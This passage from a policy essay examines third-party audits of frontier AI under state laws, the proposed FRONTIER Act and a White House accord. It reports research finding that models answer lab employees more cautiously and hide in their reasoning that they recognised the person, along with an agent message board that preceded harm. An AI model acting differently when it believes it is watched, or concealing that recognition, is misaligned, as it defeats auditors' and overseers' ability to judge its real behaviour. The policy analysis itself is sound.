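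Other states are preparing for audits without yet requiring them. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors. In California, SB 813 starts a process for setting standards, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. These laws deal with who may audit, which New York City's law on hiring tools left open, but they don't require frontier companies to give those auditors access.

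California's SB 1119 would require yearly independent audits to protect children who use companion chatbots, and would give harmed children a right to sue, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. As GovBuddy's *SB 1119* summarised the bill in September 2026, operators would assess the risks to children each year, and the audit reports would stay confidential.

From 2028, the attorney general would publish a yearly overview. In an earlier version of the proposal, the overview included a short summary of each audit and data on compliance rates, and qualified researchers could use anonymised audit data, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. If that design survives, the public would learn what share of operators comply, though less about any particular chatbot. Nobody can calculate that share for hiring tools in New York. Keeping full reports confidential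 may make operators more willing to share damaging evidence with their auditors.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of outside check. One is a yearly compliance audit for developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. This audit would be much like the one in Illinois, but the auditor could demand access to staff and systems as well as documents.

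The second check would apply to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a firm that the Department of Commerce licenses to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. An IVO could examine records, staff and systems on request, including evidence about models that the company uses only internally. The company could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO would have to report any important limit on its access.

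Under the bill, the IVO would send a report to the government and the company simultaneously at least every six months, so the company couldn't withhold it. The company would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it would do about the recommendations, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge whether that was enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend work on the model.

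Refusing access would cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month of refusal could cost about $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Officials could also read the unredacted report and its supporting evidence, and decide whether a company had removed too much from the public version.

The bill shares some of the logic of the Gujarat experiment. The government could order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. It would have to revoke the licence of an IVO whose approved models proved unsafe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But companies would still choose among licensed IVOs, as factories chose their auditors under Gujarat's old system. IVOs would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This immunity might attract more firms to the work, but it would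 remove one reason for IVOs to be careful.

The standard the IVO must apply is also difficult. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and pass the model, while one that puts it at 3% would calculate a loss of $30 billion and fail it. Full access to the company might not settle which estimate is right, so a second assessment would be much less decisive than a second measurement of a factory chimney's emissions.

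The first report from an IVO could take about two years, even with no delay in licensing. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, companies would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO, and the report could take another six months. A company that releases a major model every 110 days would release six or seven in that time. The simpler compliance audits would begin within a year.

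The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and in early September showed no action since the House had referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

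The bill has some industry support. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Companies may also like the bill's limits on state laws. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says these limits target laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. If the bill passes before 2028, the Illinois audits may never begin.

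### The White House accord

While Congress stalled, the government turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Donald Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month, Lau and colleagues report. The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

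*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

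None of these commitments covers what the auditor may see or publish, or sets a date by which an audit must be finished. The companies will also hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. An auditor could help make those standards stricter, but she has no agreed criteria to audit against until they exist.

The accord could still help auditors find problems earlier if the companies give them good access. It brings outside auditors to six companies at once, a year before the Illinois audits begin and without waiting for Congress. But a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and then refuse every request for evidence. The only consequence might be bad publicity, and only if the auditor were free to disclose the refusals.

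### Arguments over a legal mandate

Audits would add to companies' compliance costs, and opponents of a mandate worry that it would burden small companies and protect large ones. Fortune (2025) reported that when California passed SB 53, Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law could squeeze out startups and lead to "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes".

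The size thresholds answer much of the objection that audits are too burdensome. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took about 1,100 hours. At a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour, that would cost $330,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company Illinois would audit. A complete audit might cost ten times as much and take up a lot of staff time, but a company of that size could afford it. The patchwork of state laws is a stronger objection, but it is a better argument for a federal law than for no law. Illinois already plans to accept compliance with an equivalent federal audit.

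Thresholds could exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model. A company with $100 million in revenue would not be subject to the Illinois audit, however capable its model was. The FRONTIER Act has a lower revenue threshold and would cover that company, but only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI.

Qualified auditors are scarce, which may be the hardest practical problem. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. AI companies compete for the same people. Of the experts who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI, and a third works for the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53.

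Supporters reply that firms have little reason to train auditors until a mandate creates demand for them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build expertise. The FRONTIER Act's main requirement begins only once a licensed IVO has room for a client, and IVOs could subcontract specialised work. These provisions make a shortage less damaging, but under them a shortage would postpone the audits. California's ban on unregistered auditors might worsen a shortage at first, although it should keep out some incompetent auditors.

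Companies also fear leaks of model weights, trade secrets and information that would help attackers. All the serious proposals address this with confidentiality rules or inspection on the company's premises. The remaining dispute is over who decides how strict those rules are. The Illinois law mostly leaves this to the developer, which has an interest in strict rules. The FRONTIER Act's "narrowly tailored" test for IVOs is better because an auditor could challenge a rule that served mainly to obstruct the audit.

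On-site inspection carries a different risk, that auditors will lose their independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors among a company's staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also thinks auditors who socialise with employees will find it harder to criticise them.

The most serious argument against a mandate is that it could lead auditors to certify models as safe before anyone knows how to tell whether they are. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, notes that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to build. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A certificate may help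 a company reassure customers and courts even if the audit could not have found the main dangers.

In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models behaved somewhat differently depending on who they thought was talking to them, and tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. An auditor who only tests a model might therefore see it at its most cautious.

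Chiodo concludes that auditors must also sample what the model does when it doesn't expect to be watched, which requires access to records of real use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling such records won't reveal new problems before they happen. That is true of problems that leave no earlier trace, but the records contained signs of others, such as the agents' message board at OpenAI, weeks before the harm.

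Ziosi describes the timing of regulation as a dilemma, because acting too early could entrench ineffective rules and acting too late could leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 addresses this by gathering evidence first, but it will do so slowly because it relies mostly on companies' own summaries, and its incident reports will often arrive after harm has occurred. According to Fortune, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, called SB 53 a step forward but also wanted technically robust outside evaluations.

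Lawmakers could avoid part of the dilemma by giving auditors access to evidence now without requiring them to certify that a model is safe. The law could require auditors to report what they found and what the company withheld, and let them issue a disclaimer of opinion where their methods aren't good enough. Auditors would then develop better methods on real systems, and no company would get a certificate that the evidence couldn't support. But regulators may find it hard to act on a report without a verdict, and companies may find it easy to ignore.
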